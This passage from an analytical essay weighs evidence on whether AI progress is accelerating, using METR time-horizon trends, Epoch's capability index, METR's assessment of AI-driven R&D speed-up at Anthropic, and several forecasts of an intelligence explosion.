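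| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon two years after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 13 times | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 48 times | 260 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 times | 1,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the first projection is less than two weeks of work and the last is about 40 weeks. The three rates are not independent estimates, because the data for all three include the models released since 2024.

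Since steady exponential growth gives the same rate in any window, either the growth of time horizons sped up or the window that starts in 2024 shows faster growth by chance. Growth may have sped up because developers began in 2024 to train models to reason at length before answering. But a new method can bring a few years of fast gains that end once developers have exploited it, in which case the rate since 2024 would be a poor guide to the next two years.

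Measurement error can produce differences nearly as large as those in the table. Suppose the true doubling time is 131 days, and someone calculates it from two models released two years apart. If the first model's horizon is measured at half its true value and the second's at twice its true value, the result is 96 days. If the errors are reversed, it is 204 days. Fitting a line through many models averages out much of this error, but it can't remove a bias that all the newest models share, such as one caused by training on problems that resemble the test.

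Analysts also chose where to start the windows after seeing the data. Someone who tries every starting date and reports the steepest line will usually find an acceleration, even in a series that has none. A fairer test is to fix the window in advance and then check for acceleration as new models are released.

METR itself found one bias, in its statistical method, and corrected it in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lowering only the final value by 20% would lengthen the fastest doubling time by just three days, from about 89 to 92, because the horizon had grown about 300-fold at that rate.

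The test's ceiling is a bigger problem. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in May 2026 it reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Systems with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours would both pass nearly all the tasks, so the series can't reliably show whether progress is accelerating beyond 16 hours.

Other estimates of the doubling time from spring 2026 are about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the horizon at which systems succeed 80% of the time. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 52-fold in two years, which is close to the middle row of the table and far below the 300-fold growth in the last row.

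### The Epoch index

The ECI can track progress further than METR's tasks can because it combines many tests, and newer tests can replace those that have become too easy. Epoch's tables give ECI scores for models that set or nearly set the record.

| From | To | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (125.8) | o1, December 2024 (142.3) | 16.5 | 10 |
| o1, December 2024 (142.3) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | 7.7 | 11 |
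| GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (167) | 17 | 16 |

Combining the last two rows gives 14 points a year, which matches Epoch's own estimate of the trend since September 2024. The apparent acceleration in the past year may have arisen because GPT-5 was a little below the trend, which would make progress look slow before it and fast after it. Epoch's clearer finding is that the record rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Two quite different measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024, although both draw on many of the same models.

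We can also compare the trend with its causes. On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold annual increase in computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined. The usual estimates are that computing power grows four to five times a year and algorithmic efficiency three times, which gives a combined increase of 12 to 15 times. These figures agree fairly well, so most of the measured progress since 2024 can be explained without a feedback loop. The agreement also means that the trend depends on investment that can't grow fourfold every year for long.

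### Twice the pace at one company

The most direct evidence of an AI feedback loop is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

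That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that reasonable changes to the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two METR explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

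The choice of companies can create an apparent acceleration. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times. Combined growth sped up because the faster-growing company became a larger part of the total.

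The baseline is also short, since METR compared the past year with only the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured baseline, the ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. METR also warned that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate improvement in other work.

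It is hard to tell from one year of data whether a trend has sped up or jumped once. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and then by 28.5 in the latest year. Its growth rate may have nearly doubled, or one unusually good model may have added 13.5 points while the underlying rate stayed the same. In the first case, we should expect another 28.5 points next year, and in the second only 15.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, since including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models are useful evidence, but Anthropic trained the newest three within a few months, and outsiders can't test them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,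 on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments and colleagues. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up research there but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

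A twofold speed-up is plausible on this evidence, but so is a speed-up of 1.4 times. The result still counts against forecasters who expected almost no effect this year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

### What the forecasts of 2026 rest on

In September, before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists his reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last, and further progress needs exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign of an acceleration yet,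 and METR's result weakens that part of his case most.

Naam's loop is much weaker than the one Cunningham and colleagues calculated, but much of the gap could come from how much AI helps researchers. In their model, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to AI making researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. That range overlaps with the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey earlier in 2026. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress is becoming more expensive. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects faster change because AI went from unreliable arithmetic to important mathematical results in about three years. He thinks the same persistence is useful in AI research.

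Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws the strongest conclusion from METR's result. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

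The arithmetic resembles Yudkowsky's chip example. If two years' worth of progress took 12 months, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last, the next steps take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and all of them together fit into one year. But the record contains at most one doubling of the pace, and we would need at least two to see whether doublings compound.

AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies more on time horizons. In its "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, a September paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others suggested that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours. Getting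 there from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would take one doubling every 4.7 months, which is close to AI Futures' estimate. The date therefore fits the recent trend but not the slower one since 2019. It also depends on whether success on METR's well-defined tasks carries over to open-ended research.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and people with strong forecasting records and got much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Forecasters with strong records gave 2047. To meet the survey's standard, a machine must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This explains part of the difference in dates, because AI could speed up its own development long before it met that standard.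 The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

| Forecast | Main evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Industrial and earlier economic history, with animal and human brains | AI resembles earlier jumps in growth |
| Yudkowsky | Human evolution, and reasoning about how researchers improve chips | Machines can quickly reinvest their gains in better thinking |
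| Cunningham and colleagues | Measurements of AI in an economic model of research | Past growth rates and workers' reports are roughly right |
| Naam | Measurements of AI and of diminishing returns | The loop won't strengthen several-fold soon |
| Cotra | METR's measurements at Anthropic | The acceleration compounds |
| AI Futures, and Hinton and colleagues | Recent AI trends | The trends continue beyond what current tests can measure |
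| Forecasting Research Institute | Judgement of experts and experienced forecasters | The panel weighs mixed evidence well |

The newer forecasts mostly avoid the weaknesses of analogies with animals and factories, but they rely on records even shorter than the industrial one. Their advantage is that events can soon prove them wrong. If the acceleration compounds, Anthropic's pace should double again within months. If the loop is about as strong as Cunningham and colleagues calculated, the pace should level off at a little over twice the old rate. Another year of measurements could distinguish these outcomes if researchers have tests hard enough for the new models and companies publish the results.
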